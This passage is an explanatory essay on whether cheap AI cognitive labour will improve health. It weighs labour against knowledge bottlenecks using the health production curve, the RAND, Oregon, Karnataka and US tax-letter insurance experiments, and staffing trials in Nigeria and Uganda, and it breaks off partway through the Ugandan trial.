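# Knowledge bottlenecks and labor bottlenecks in forecasts of AI's effect on medicine

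## What limits health: too little skilled work or too little knowledge

Artificial intelligence (AI) is making cognitive labor (thinking, reading, judging and writing) cheaper. Much of medicine is work of this kind, since doctors read scans, diagnose patients and choose drugs, and researchers read papers and design experiments. Forecasters disagree about how much this will improve health, and they disagree more about medicine than about AI. Two people can expect the same progress in AI and still make opposite forecasts because they disagree about why patients now fall ill and die.

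Economists often approach such questions by looking for the weak link, the part of a process that is hardest to replace. That part limits the speed of the whole process, so speeding up the other parts does little. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of work by the economist Charles Jones, uses this idea to argue that AI will add only modestly to economic growth for some time. It also suggests that gains in health may matter more to human well-being than the added growth. The possible size of those gains depends on which part of medicine is the weak link.

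### Four limits on health

A labor bottleneck exists when medicine has an effective treatment but people's health suffers because the skilled work needed to deliver it is scarce or unaffordable. Examples include a clinic with one nurse for a whole district and a hospital where a tired doctor misreads an X-ray that a rested doctor would have read correctly.

A knowledge bottleneck exists where people lose health because nobody yet knows a treatment that would prevent the loss. Hiring more doctors does not help in these cases, because they have no such treatment to offer.

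A delivery barrier is anything other than a shortage of skilled work or knowledge that keeps a known treatment from a patient, such as price, distance, rules, equipment or the patient's own choice. *Is American Health Care Uniquely Inefficient?* (Garber and Skinner, 2008) gives an example from Britain, which sharply restricted its number of CT scanners. Lung cancer patients there in the 1990s were less likely to be scanned before surgery, so surgeons were more likely to operate on patients with inoperable tumors. Greater skill at reading scans would not have helped patients who were never scanned.

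The testing constraint is the time, money, patients and permissions that researchers need to learn from experiments, above all in humans. Thinking alone cannot replace these. Dario Amodei, a strong optimist who heads the AI company Anthropic, accepts this in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he notes that cells and animals run at a fixed speed and that experiments on people often take years. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from more thinking when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

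Cheap cognitive labor could directly relieve a labor bottleneck, at least where the missing work isn't physical, but it could relieve a knowledge bottleneck only as fast as testing allows. It may do nothing about a delivery barrier, or it may provide a way around it, as when a phone consultation makes a long journey unnecessary.

### The health production curve

Imagine a graph with the amount of care on the horizontal axis and the health of a population on the vertical one. With the knowledge of the day fixed, the line rises steeply at first, because the first vaccines and antibiotics save many lives, and then it flattens. This is the health production curve, and a short formula captures it:

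H = A · f(care)

H is health, A is the state of medical knowledge, and f is a function that rises with the amount of care, with diminishing returns. More care moves a population to the right along the curve, while a new treatment raises A and lifts the whole curve, so the same amount of care yields more health.

In 2007 the economists Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, fitted a detailed version to American data (this is the same Charles Jones). For each age group they used, in simplified notation,

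H = A₀ · (T · s · w)^e

H is the inverse of the death rate from causes other than accidents and homicide, so halving that rate doubles H. T is technology, s is spending on care relative to income, and w covers everything else, such as education and pollution. Separating out spending gives H = [A₀ · (T · w)^e] · s^e. The bracket corresponds to A, though it also includes education and clean air, and s^e corresponds to f(care).

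The exponent e sets how fast the curve flattens. One percent more care raises H by about e percent. Hall and Jones estimated values between 0.25 and 0.40 for the very young and the middle-aged, and only 0.042 for the oldest. By these estimates, doubling care would lower the death rate of a middle-aged group by roughly 16 to 24 percent, and that of the oldest people by about 3 percent.

The formula also shows why the average and marginal effects of care can differ so much. The average effect is the health that all care produces divided by the amount of care, and the marginal effect is the health that the last unit adds. Here the marginal effect equals e times the average effect, so for the oldest group the last dollar does about 4 percent as much good as the average dollar. (This overstates the average effect, because the formula attributes all of a person's health to care and implies that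 somebody who never sees a doctor has none.) Vaccines and emergency surgery can therefore be enormously valuable while marginal care, the extra care people receive when care becomes cheaper or more plentiful, achieves very little.

What counts as marginal care also changes from study to study, as the economist Robin Hanson notes in a comment included in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*. In a comparison of regions, marginal care is whatever doctors do in high-spending places but not in low-spending ones, while in a comparison of large and small hospitals it is a different set of treatments. Chandra and Skinner (2011), in *Technology Growth and Expenditure Growth in Health Care*, show in a model that the productivity of care depends both on the shape of the curve relating care to health and on how much a treatment's effect varies between patients.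 The value of extra care depends heavily on who gets it, because a drug that saves one patient may do nothing for another.

Hall and Jones used their equation to divide up the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 2000. Averaged over age groups, they attribute 35 percent to technology, which shifts the curve, 32 percent to the growing share of resources going to care, which is movement along it, and 33 percent to other causes. These estimates are less reliable than their precision suggests, because they assumed the share for other causes outright and also assumed that medical technology improved at the same rate as the rest of the economy. If it improved one percentage point a year faster, technology's share rises to 40 percent and the share for resources falls to 27 percent.

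A real health system can also lie below the curve, because it wastes some of what it has. Garber and Skinner cite beta blockers, which cost pennies a day and can cut deaths after a heart attack by 25 percent. In the mid-1990s, 5 percent of heart attack patients in McAllen, Texas, received them, compared with more than 80 percent in Rochester, New York. At the same time, American surgeons were performing spinal fusions that brought marginal relief and caused more complications than conservative treatment. The blogger afrakt concludes in *A very simple argument* that a system that both underuses valuable care and overuses useless care is not on the curve, and so cannot be on its flat part.

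This makes studies that find little benefit from extra spending hard to interpret. Suppose one country spends twice as much as another and its people are no healthier. Both may be on the same flat curve of health against spending, or the bigger spender may be on a lower curve that still slopes upward. Garber and Skinner point out that researchers usually observe only one point for each country, which isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. The distinction matters for AI because if the curve is flat, more care of the usual kind is nearly worthless and better health must wait for new knowledge. If the country is on a lower curve, better decisions about who needs which treatment could improve health without new science.

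### A test for sorting deaths

In most cases, the test is whether unlimited free access to today's best doctors would have prevented the death. If not, the bottleneck was knowledge. If so, medicine already knew enough, and the problem was either too little skilled work or a barrier to delivering care.

Doctors already know how to treat high blood pressure, since cheap and familiar drugs lower it and reduce the risk of stroke and heart attack. Yet according to WHO's *Uncontrolled high blood pressure puts over a billion people at risk* (2025), 1.4 billion people had the condition in 2024 and just over one in five had it under control. This is partly a labor bottleneck, because someone has to measure the pressure, choose a drug and adjust the dose. Treatment is also limited by the supply of medicines, which even an excellent AI doctor could not fix. Only 28 percent of low-income countries told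 WHO that all the recommended medicines were generally available in pharmacies or primary care.

A patient may have a rare disease that a specialist would recognize within minutes, but that the local doctor has never seen and treats as something common. If a treatment exists, the obstacle is almost purely a labor bottleneck, because the necessary knowledge exists but the local doctor lacks it. This is the most favorable case for AI. If no treatment exists, a correct diagnosis may spare the patient useless procedures, but the death falls under the knowledge bottleneck.

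More skilled medical care would not cure advanced Alzheimer's disease. Even the best doctors cannot restore what the disease has destroyed, and nobody fully understands what causes it. Amodei is optimistic about preventing it one day but thinks existing damage may be very hard to reverse. New knowledge could therefore come too late for people who are ill now.

In *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*, Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018) compared the share of patients who died from each of 61 conditions in 137 low- and middle-income countries with the share in 23 rich countries with strong health systems. After excluding deaths that public health measures could have prevented, they estimated that good care would have averted 8.6 million deaths in 2016. About 3.6 million of these deaths were among people who had not used health care for their condition,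 and the other 5.0 million were among people who had used it but received poor care.

A large number of people therefore died of conditions for which effective care was already known. The total depends on the standard of comparison, and it drops to 5.6 million when the reference is four well-performing middle-income countries. "Poor care" also includes both a nurse's wrong decision and a shortage of medicines, so better judgment alone would not have prevented all 5.0 million deaths. The study can't measure how much missing knowledge limits health, because the researchers chose conditions for which care was already known to help.

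The test becomes unclear when treatment depends on the patient's choices. A patient who understands the risk and declines a blood pressure drug has created the barrier to delivery themselves, but many others gradually stop treatment without ever refusing it. Casey Mulligan's *Producing Health*, a US health department report that argues for competition over central planning, treats patients and families as part of the workforce that produces health. It cites a World Health Organization figure that adherence to treatment averages about 50 percent among chronically ill patients in developed countries, and a study in which 20 to 30 percent of electronic prescriptions were never filled. A doctor with unlimited time might have explained the drug better or phoned every week. On that view, some apparent choices are really labor bottlenecks. Kruk and colleagues take this view of anyone who has ever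 sought care, because they count keeping the patient in treatment as the health system's job.

Whether access to the best doctors would have prevented a death also depends on when we imagine that access beginning. They could do little for a lifelong smoker in the last month of lung cancer, but might have done a great deal thirty years earlier. And since everyone dies of something, "prevented" has to mean "postponed by a worthwhile amount". Curing pneumonia in a patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease, for example, may not delay death by much.

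### The skeptical argument in steps

The case against expecting large health gains from AI soon runs as follows.

1. Marginal care adds little to health.
2. Cheap AI labor mostly buys more marginal care.
3. So large gains in health need new knowledge.
4. More than a shortage of thinking holds back new knowledge.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect even very capable AI to improve health slowly. Different kinds of evidence bear on each step.

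Experiments that gave some people cheaper care, or more doctors and nurses, test the first premise most directly. Comparisons of regions, hospitals and insurance rules also test it, but with more risk that the groups differed from the start. If such studies show a flat curve, they also support the skeptic's view that much more of the same care would do little, because a curve that flattens stays flat further out.

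That point depends on the words "the same care", and so on the second premise. Trials of AI in clinics can show whether it adds more of the usual visits and tests or corrects mistakes and finds patients whom doctors miss. Past price falls suggest that use will grow. In Weill Cornell's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?*, Dr. Khullar observes that more patients received cataract surgery and joint replacement after these became more efficient, and suggests that AI could do the same for other services. This supports only half of the premise, because cataract surgery restores sight and the additional operations were therefore valuable.

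The third step has a gap because it follows only if AI can do little to help patients get known treatments they now miss. Studies of marginal care in rich countries provide little evidence about a district with no doctor. Counts of avoidable deaths are relevant, as is the history of rising life expectancy, which can show how much past improvement came from discovery and how much from spreading what doctors already knew.

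The evidence for the fourth premise comes from the record of drug research, which shows where projects stall, and from mathematical models of how much one slow input holds back the rest.

The main positions differ in which of these steps they accept. Robin Hanson, in *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, holds that marginal medical care typically has a small effect on health that is worth little relative to its cost. Kruk and colleagues hold that better care with existing knowledge would save millions of lives a year in poorer countries. Mulligan looks to patients, families and looser rules on who may supply care. The economist Eli Dourado expects regulation and the cost of trials to keep AI from transforming medicine. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, argues that better drug candidates alone will not speed up trials. Amodei, by contrast,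 predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

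## Experiments that made medical care cheaper

The most direct way to test whether marginal care improves health is to make care cheaper for randomly chosen people and compare their health with other people's a few years later. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, whereas people with generous insurance usually differ from people without it in income, age and habits. If the groups' health later differs by more than chance would explain, the cheaper care is the likely cause.

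Four large experiments of this kind dominate the debate. The first ran at six American sites in the 1970s. Two others took place in Oregon and in the Indian state of Karnataka. Another ran across the United States and came about because the tax authority ran short of money for a mailing.

### The RAND experiment

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran its Health Insurance Experiment between 1974 and 1981. It assigned families at random to different insurance plans. One plan made all care free. The others required cost sharing, meaning that families paid part of each bill themselves, up to 95 percent of it. A yearly cap limited the damage: no family paid more than 15 percent of its income or $1,000 (about $4,000 in 2011 dollars), whichever was lower. Each family stayed in its plan for three to five years. (Some later accounts give eight years, which is roughly how long the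 whole project lasted.)

*The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* (Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein, 2013) re-analyzed the spending of the 5,811 people in these plans. People with free care used $2,170 worth of care a year, in 2011 dollars, and people on the 95 percent plan used $845, or 39 percent, less. About three-quarters of the difference was in outpatient care, such as visits to a doctor's office.

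The experiment produced a large difference in care but a much smaller difference in health. *Does Free Care Improve Adults' Health?* (Brook, Ware and Rogers, 1983) studied 3,958 participants aged 14 to 61. Free care improved vision by 0.2 lines on an eye chart among people with poor eyesight, and lowered diastolic pressure (the second number in a reading) by 3 mm Hg among poor people with high blood pressure. The study found no statistically significant effect on eight other measures of health and habits, meaning any differences could be due to chance. For the average participant, the confidence intervals (the ranges of effects compatible with the data) were narrow enough to rule out anything but a minimal effect in either direction. *Effects of Cost Sharing on Physiological Health, Health Practices, and Worry* (Keeler, Sloss and colleagues, 1987) examined 20 further physical measures. People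 who had to pay for care did better on 12 of them and significantly worse on only one, near vision.

*The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) reports that families who had to pay for care cut both highly effective care and care that rarely helps by about a third. RAND's analysts grouped illnesses by how well outpatient care was known to work. For acute conditions where care is highly effective, 28 percent of adults with free care sought treatment in a given year, compared with 19 percent of those who paid. For conditions where care rarely helps, the figures were 11 and 7 percent. Inappropriate hospital stays made up 23 percent of all stays whether or not patients paid.

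Uneven participation weakens the experiment. According to Aron-Dine and colleagues, 37 percent of the people assigned to the 95 percent plan refused to join or left early, compared with 12 percent for the free plan. If people who expected to be ill were more likely to refuse the 95 percent plan, those who stayed would be healthier than a random group, which would hide some of the benefit of free care. The bias would run the other way if healthy people were more likely to refuse. Aron-Dine and colleagues checked how this affects the spending results but not the health results, partly because the public data on health are incomplete.

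### The proposal to cut medicine in half

Hanson (2007), in *Cut Medicine in Half*, concluded from the RAND experiment and from studies comparing regions that the United States could halve its medical spending without substantial net harm to health. He reasoned that medicine mixes helpful and harmful treatments. When prices or local habits change the amount of care, both kinds seem to change by roughly equal amounts, so the effects on health nearly cancel. He took the RAND results to suggest that a country could cut about 30 percent this way, and he raised the figure to 50 percent because Americans spend so much more than people in other countries without being obviously healthier. He equated the saving with an 8 percent pay raise. He would have cut subsidies and tax exemptions for medicine first and left research budgets alone, and he did not object to spending more on immunization, infant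 care or emergencies.

Hanson's considered claim is that marginal care typically does little for its cost, not that it does nothing. Many readers take him to believe that medicine doesn't work, and some of his wording suggests this. In a passage quoted in *What's Convincing Evidence?*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, he called medicine on average "useless or harmful on the margin".

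RAND's numbers allow a rough check of that claim about value for money. The blood pressure result is the only one with a plausible link to survival. Hanson calculates that, if real, it would add about fifty days to the average participant's life. If free care costs an extra $845 a year over forty adult years, those fifty days cost about $34,000, or nearly $250,000 per year of life. But RAND's researchers also made a calculation for people at high risk, which Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites against Hanson. They estimated that free care would prevent about 11 deaths over five years among every 1,000 fifty-year-old men at elevated risk. At the same annual cost, that is around $380,000 per death averted, or less than $20,000 per year of life if each man lives another twenty years. (This ignores spending after the five years and assumes that free care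 adds no more to spending on high-risk men than on anyone else.) Free care therefore looks like poor value for the average participant but very good value for men with untreated high blood pressure.

The argument here depends on whether the blood pressure effect was real. Hanson would set it aside because RAND tracked about thirty measures, and roughly one should reach the 3 percent significance level by chance even if care does nothing. If the measures were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 60 percent. Alexander thinks the details make chance an unlikely explanation, and his argument seems stronger. *How Free Care Reduced Hypertension in the Health Insurance Experiment* (Keeler, Brook and Goldberg, 1985) reports that free care lowered blood pressure by 1.9 mm Hg among people with hypertension, and by 3.5 among those with low incomes, compared with 0.8 across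 all participants. It also reports the steps that led to the drop: people with free care saw doctors more often, and the doctors detected and treated more hypertension. If the effect were due to chance, there would be no particular reason for it to appear mainly in people with a treatable condition, alongside more treatment.

David Cutler, a health economist at Harvard, answered the proposal in Cato Unbound's *Use a Scalpel, Not a Meat Cleaver* (2007). He accepted much of it. He thought Americans could cut about 25 percent of spending as unneeded care and another 10 percent as administrative waste, and that with better information systems and fewer errors the savings could approach half. But he objected to the method, because patients appear to cut back indiscriminately when care costs more. In the RAND experiment, some stopped taking their blood pressure drugs. He preferred to monitor what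 doctors do and pay them more for better care.

Cutler also posed a choice between today's care at today's prices and 1975's care plus $5,000 a year, the amount by which spending per person had grown. He had met no more than a handful of people who would take the money. Their preference for today's care is good evidence that medical progress is worth its cost, and Cutler cited the fall in deaths after heart attacks as an example. It is weaker evidence against Hanson, because the choice combines a shift of the health production curve with a movement along it. Someone can value the new treatments highly while doubting the value of the last few visits and scans.

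Dana Goldman, then a health economist at RAND, took a position between them in Cato Unbound's *Half Right*. He argued that care is worth its price on average, but that the marginal dollar may not buy much because patients differ enormously in how much a treatment helps them. He also noted that many effective drugs arrived after the RAND experiment ended. Hanson kept asking his critics for a specific reason to distrust the studies. Cutler had argued by analogy that nobody concludes Americans would be unaffected by losing 30 percent of their income, even though average happiness may not track national income. In *Still Seeking Specific Critiques*, Hanson replied that this only shows that happiness studies fail to control for other differences between countries, and he asked which controls the medical studies lack. That is hard to answer for the RAND experiment, since random assignment is supposed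 to make such controls unnecessary. Alexander later pressed a better criticism, that most such experiments are too small to detect the effects medicine should have.

### The Oregon lottery

In 2008 Oregon had room for more adults in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The state held a lottery, drawing about 30,000 names from a waiting list of almost 90,000. About two years later, Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013, *The Oregon Experiment*) interviewed and examined 12,229 people in the Portland area, of whom 6,387 had won the lottery and 5,842 had not.

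Winning only gave people the right to apply. Many winners never did, or turned out to be ineligible, so the lottery raised the share of people with Medicaid by just 24 percentage points. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of being insured by dividing the effect of winning by 0.24. Suppose winners' blood pressure is on average 0.2 points lower than losers'. If only one winner in four gained insurance because of the lottery, and the lottery affected health in no other way, then insurance must have lowered blood pressure by an average of 0.8 points in those who gained it. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, with the lottery as the instrument. The method is sound, but in this example it multiplies the random error by four as well as the effect.

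By this method, Medicaid increased office visits by 2.7 a year, from 5.5 in the control group, and spending by about $1,170, or 35 percent. Women over 50 were about twice as likely to have a mammogram. Hospital admissions and emergency visits did not change significantly.

Baicker and colleagues found that Medicaid had no significant effect on blood pressure, cholesterol or HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. But it lowered the share of people who screened positive for depression by about 9 percentage points, from 30 percent in the control group. It also nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills (those above 30 percent of income), so some of the improvement in mood may have come from financial protection rather than treatment. Hanson notes that people's ratings of their own health rose mostly before they had received any treatment.

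### What a small study can't see

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. A study with low power will usually find no significant effect, even if one exists.

Alexander's main objection to Hanson is that insurance experiments have very little statistical power. He argues that insurance has to lead to more visits, the visits to more diagnoses, the diagnoses to more treatment, and the treatment to better health. Some people drop out at every step, so an effect that is large for a patient who starts a new drug becomes tiny once researchers average it over everyone who gained insurance.

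The diabetes result from Oregon is the clearest example, and Baicker and colleagues work it through themselves. Medicaid raised the share of people taking a diabetes drug by 5.4 percentage points. Clinical trials suggest that such drugs lower HbA1c by about 1 point on average. If the drugs worked exactly as well in Oregon as in the trials, average HbA1c among the insured should have fallen by

0.054 × 1 ≈ 0.05 points.

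The measured change was a rise of 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.11. Zero and a fall of 0.05 both lie well inside that interval, so the result is consistent with the drugs working as advertised or having no effect.

The interval also shows that the study was unlikely to detect the predicted effect. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.05, the same size as that effect, which gives only about a one-in-six chance of a statistically significant result. A conventional 80 percent chance would have required roughly eight times as many people. Power was lower still for other outcomes. The Incidental Economist's *Updated power calculation* finds that the analysis of the share of people with HbA1c in the diabetic range was underpowered by a factor of 23, and the blog's later post, *What about power for the blood pressure result?*, finds that the blood pressure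 analysis was no better powered.

Alexander makes the same point about blood pressure with a deliberately absurd calculation. Medicaid raised the use of blood pressure drugs by 0.7 percentage points and lowered diastolic pressure by 0.8 points, but neither change was statistically significant. If the extra drugs caused the whole fall, each new user's pressure must have dropped by more than 100 points, which would be fatal. This shows that the estimates are mostly noise, and that the experiment couldn't have ruled out that the drugs work very well.

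The Oregon results still rule out a dramatic improvement in blood pressure or predicted cardiovascular risk within two years. Baicker and Finkelstein, two of the lead researchers, pointed out in a reply reproduced by The Incidental Economist that they could reject falls in diastolic pressure of more than 2.7 mm Hg, whereas earlier non-random studies of Medicaid had shown falls of 6 to 9. They could also reject a fall of more than 20 percent in the predicted ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. They could not reject the modest improvement expected from the drug trials.

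The objection also doesn't apply equally to all four experiments. Brook and colleagues considered RAND's intervals narrow for the average participant, at least on the general measures of health. Alexander says he was moderately surprised that scores didn't improve on any of RAND's general health questionnaires, and he can't fully explain it.

When a study has low statistical power, the conclusion people draw from it depends on what they already believed, which may be the main reason Alexander and Hanson disagree. Alexander starts from thousands of clinical trials in which specific treatments worked, and he doesn't think an insurance study that found no significant effect is a reason to doubt them. Hanson thinks selective publication and flexible analysis have corrupted much of that literature, so he gives most weight to large randomized trials of medicine in aggregate, where researchers can't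 easily hide a disappointing result. In *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, Alexander replies that leading medical journals have required researchers to register their trials in advance since 2005, which makes such manipulation much harder. He compares Hanson's preference to testing whether guns kill by handing out vouchers for guns and counting murder convictions two years later. If only three voucher holders ever shot at anyone, and all three killed their target, the three extra deaths still would not be statistically significant.

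### Hospital insurance in Karnataka

The Indian experiment was larger and longer. Researchers followed about 52,300 people in more than 10,000 families for three and a half years and offered some of them free or cheaper hospital insurance, which raised the share with insurance from 60 to 79 percent. They examined 82 outcomes and, after correcting for the number of tests, found only three significant effects on health among more than 600 estimates, about what chance could produce. These figures are as Hanson and Alexander quote them from the paper.

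Hanson and Alexander read the same paper but disagreed about whether the experiment had changed people's care at all. Alexander said it hardly had, because hospital births and surgery didn't become significantly more common and insurance was so new to the area that many people couldn't use it. Among those who tried, 55 percent at eighteen months and 69 percent at three and a half years said the doctor hadn't accepted their card. Hanson replied that the free-insurance group used insurance more than the control group did. The annual rates of use were 13.46 and 7.72 percent at eighteen months, and 2.56 and 0.64 percent at three and a half years.

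Alexander objected that these totals include spillovers (the effect of one household's insurance on its neighbors) and that the direct effect of being offered insurance was not significant. In *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, Hanson didn't see why that mattered. He argued that if the whole group used far more hospital care and its health stayed the same, the study is evidence against marginal care. He also couldn't see how a study with 52,000 subjects had too little statistical power.

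Hanson is right that spillovers count. If the insurance led people to seek more care, the effect on their health matters whether they learned to use it from an official or a neighbor. But he relies on relative increases, although statistical power depends on the absolute increase. A rise from 7.72 to 13.46 percent is 74 percent in relative terms, but only about 6 more people in every 100 used their insurance in a year. Suppose those extra users improved by half a standard deviation on some measure of health, a large effect. The whole group's average would rise by about 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers could not rule out average effects of 0.11. Even if three times as many people had used the insurance at some point over the full period, the average benefit would still have been too small to rule out.

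These rates are also an imperfect measure of care, because a patient who used insurance for an operation might otherwise have paid cash for it. More use of insurance can mean more care, less debt, or both. The figures for surgery and hospital births were flat, which suggests that the increase in actual care was small.

Hanson also reviewed four other insurance trials, in Kenya, Nicaragua, Cambodia and Mexico. The Mexican trial covered more than half a million people. He found no sign that any of them had changed how much care people used, so he concluded that they provide no evidence about the effect of medicine on health. The same reasoning applies, to a lesser degree, to the Karnataka trial.

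### The tax letters

In 2017 the US tax authority planned to write to about 4.5 million households that had paid a penalty for going without health insurance, urging them to buy some. The money ran out after 3.9 million letters. Officials had chosen the recipients at random, so the remaining 0.6 million households formed a control group. This group was far larger than those in the RAND and Oregon experiments, so the economists Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin could study deaths directly.

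The letters raised the share of recipients who got insurance by only a little over one percentage point, and by Hanson's account recipients averaged 0.23 more months of coverage over the next two years. Yet among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, there was one fewer death for every 1,648 people who were sent a letter, according to the passages Alexander quotes. This fall in mortality of 0.06 percentage points had a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about one time in a hundred if the letters had no effect. The economists found no effect in children or younger adults.

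Alexander thought this experiment finally had enough statistical power and that its result was consistent with the clinical trials. Hanson first called the result marginal, then made two more specific objections after reading the paper closely.

Hanson's first objection concerns the age range. The paper includes estimates for five other ranges, with p-values of 0.044, 0.052, 0.069, 0.252 and 0.319. All are higher than the 0.01 for the range the authors preferred, and Hanson suspects that they chose it because it gave the strongest result. Jacob Goldin replied, in an email printed by Astral Codex Ten, that they had chosen the range to maximize statistical power. Younger people rarely die, and the letters persuaded fewer of them to buy insurance, so adding them to the sample should weaken the result even if the effect is real.

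The second objection is that the effect is too large to believe. The instrumental-variable method divides the fall in deaths by the small amount of added insurance, which yields an estimate that each month of coverage cut mortality over the period by about 10 percent. Hanson compounds this over two years. Since 0.899 to the 24th power is about 0.08, fully insured people would die at roughly one-thirteenth the rate of the uninsured. Even the low end of the confidence interval, 2.2 percent a month, would mean 41 percent lower mortality. He adds that the estimate is seven times as large as the one from simply comparing people who had more insurance with people who had less.

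Goldin replied that the first months of coverage may do more good than later ones, so one can't extrapolate their effect over two years. He also said the simple comparison is a poor benchmark because people who choose to buy insurance differ from those who don't. He agreed that the true effect is probably near the low end of the interval, and he described the experiment as strong evidence about the effect's direction but weak evidence about its size.

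That reading seems right. Studies with little statistical power, even very big ones, often produce implausibly large estimates, because a small true effect reaches significance only when luck exaggerates it. Goldin's best evidence that luck doesn't fully explain the result comes from three other checks. Death rates in the two groups were the same before the mailing and diverged afterward. There was no gap among people who were already insured when the letters arrived. And when the economists reshuffled people into fake treatment and control groups a thousand times, almost none of the fake differences were as large as the real one. Alexander found this convincing, although he had earlier been willing to argue his case without the study.

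### Where Hanson and Alexander ended up

Alexander and Hanson turned out to be closer than their first posts suggested. Alexander thinks that lots of medicine is useless and that most doctors would agree. His examples include needless tests, antibiotics for viral infections and some operations that work only as placebos. He was puzzled that Hanson could propose cutting half of medicine while insisting that nobody needs to work out which half first. He offered three positions to choose from: we can't tell good treatments from bad, but they help on average; we can't tell, and on average they aren't worth it; or we can tell, and should drop the bad ones.

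Hanson chose the last, with reservations. He doubts that the treatments doctors already regard as dubious add up to half of medicine, and he doesn't claim that the rest works "well". He listed ways a patient could recognize marginal care. The patient could look up how a treatment fares in the Cochrane reviews, which pool evidence from trials, or ask whether doctors in low-spending regions use it. They could also ask how strongly their doctor recommends it, and decline if the answer is lukewarm, or consider whether they would pay for it without insurance. Alexander replied that he basically agreed, called the position reasonable and apologized for his suspicion. They still disagree about the insurance studies.

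The last item on Hanson's list is the doubtful one, because families in the RAND experiment who had to pay for care gave up highly effective care about as readily as care that rarely helps. The other items depend on someone knowing the evidence, and that knowledge is a kind of cognitive labor.

### From cheaper insurance to cheaper AI

If AI only makes the usual visits and tests cheaper for people who already have access to doctors, these experiments are a fair guide to its effects. They suggest that people will use noticeably more care, that average health will improve too little to detect within a few years, and that most of the gain will go to poor and sick people with conditions doctors know how to treat. Anyone forecasting a large jump in health from more of the same care has to explain why none appeared in the RAND experiment.

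But insurance changes the price of care without changing its quality. RAND's participants mostly saw the same doctors whichever plan they had. When reviewers checked their care against standards of good practice, Brook and colleagues report, it met the criteria only 62 percent of the time, and cost sharing made little difference. An AI system that caught the other 38 percent would change the quality of care, which all four experiments held fixed. Hanson's own explanation for the flat results is that helpful and harmful treatments cancel out in marginal care. If that is right, a system that could tell them apart would improve health.

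The experiments also left patients to decide which extra care to take. In RAND, price mainly affected whether people saw a doctor at all, and had only a modest effect on what happened after that. Alexander cites a finding that only about 60 percent of the people who gained insurance in Oregon saw a doctor for non-emergency care. A medical chatbot that waits for questions would probably face the same limit, since people who feel well usually don't ask about their blood pressure. A system that searched patient records for untreated hypertension and contacted those patients would start at a later step in Alexander's chain, where RAND's gains came from.

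The experiments were also short. The people who gained Medicaid in Oregon had it for 17 months on average, and RAND's families were in their plans for five years at most. Treating high blood pressure or high cholesterol prevents heart attacks over decades, so studies this short have to rely mainly on intermediate measures and can miss much of the eventual benefit. RAND also tested the medicine of the 1970s. It found no effect on smoking or weight, but doctors then had no good drugs for either, and an extra visit mostly meant extra advice. More care could not have changed that, because there was a knowledge bottleneck. Some of the missing drugs now exist, but nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

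## Experiments that added doctors, nurses and health workers

Insurance experiments make care cheaper but leave patients to find it. Other experiments add skilled workers directly. Researchers randomly choose some places to receive a doctor, a nurse or a trained neighbor, then later compare deaths or illness there with places where they sent nobody. If a shortage of skilled work is killing people, fewer should die where the workers go. Many of these trials took place in poor rural areas, where child deaths are common enough for a moderate-sized trial to detect a change.

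### A doctor for a year in Nigeria

*When a Doctor Falls from the Sky* (Okeke, 2021) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of skill alone. It covered 180 areas of Nigeria, each with about 7,000 people and a government health center. A typical center had five staff, such as nurses and community health workers, and almost no centers had a doctor. The government sent a recently qualified doctor to 60 of the areas for about a year. Another 60 received an additional mid-level worker, trained to a similar level as the existing staff, and the last 60 received no additional worker. No center got extra drugs or equipment.

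A new doctor brings both better judgment and extra labor, and the mid-level group helps separate their effects. If only the extra labor mattered, the mid-level workers should have saved as many lives as the doctors.

Okeke followed 9,126 children whose mothers had joined the study while pregnant. About 3.6 percent of babies had been dying in their first week. That rate fell by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, or about a fifth, where a doctor arrived, but didn't change measurably where a mid-level worker arrived. The drop was among babies whose mothers had lived near the new doctor for more of the pregnancy. McManus, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of "When a Doctor Falls from the Sky"*, re-ran the analysis with other controls and methods and got nearly the same estimates.

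The doctors knew more than the existing staff, despite having about two years of experience compared with eleven. In tests of medical knowledge, a doctor at the 20th percentile scored about as well as a mid-level worker at the 80th. Observers who sat in on consultations found that doctors were 25 percentage points more likely than existing staff to reach a diagnosis and 11 points less likely to prescribe antibiotics. One doctor wrote that the center had been treating every feverish child for malaria, including children who had tonsillitis or pneumonia.

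The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction. According to women's health cards, the postings raised the share of women who saw a doctor during pregnancy or birth by 22 percentage points. Suppose the doctors helped only the women they saw. A fall of 0.7 points across all births would then require a fall among those women's babies of

0.7 / 0.22 ≈ 3.2 points,

when only 3.6 percent of babies were dying to begin with. Unless they mostly saw women at unusually high risk, the doctors would have had to prevent almost nine deaths in ten. Part of the estimate may be luck. Part may be the doctors' influence on their colleagues, since managers of the health centers were about 13 points more likely to credit a doctor than a mid-level worker with introducing new ways of doing things.

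### Neighbors with medicines in Uganda

The health workers in the best-known Ugandan trial had far less training. *Reducing Child Mortality in the Last Mile* (Björkman Nyqvist, Guariso and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in 214 villages, 115 of which received a "community health promoter". Each promoter was a local woman with two weeks of training. She visited homes, advised mothers, sent severe cases to a health center, and sold medicines and household goods at a small profit. Her stock included malaria drugs, bed nets and oral rehydration salts, a cheap powder that keeps children with diarrhea from dying of dehydration. She also earned about 65 cents for each pregnant woman she registered and each newborn she visited.

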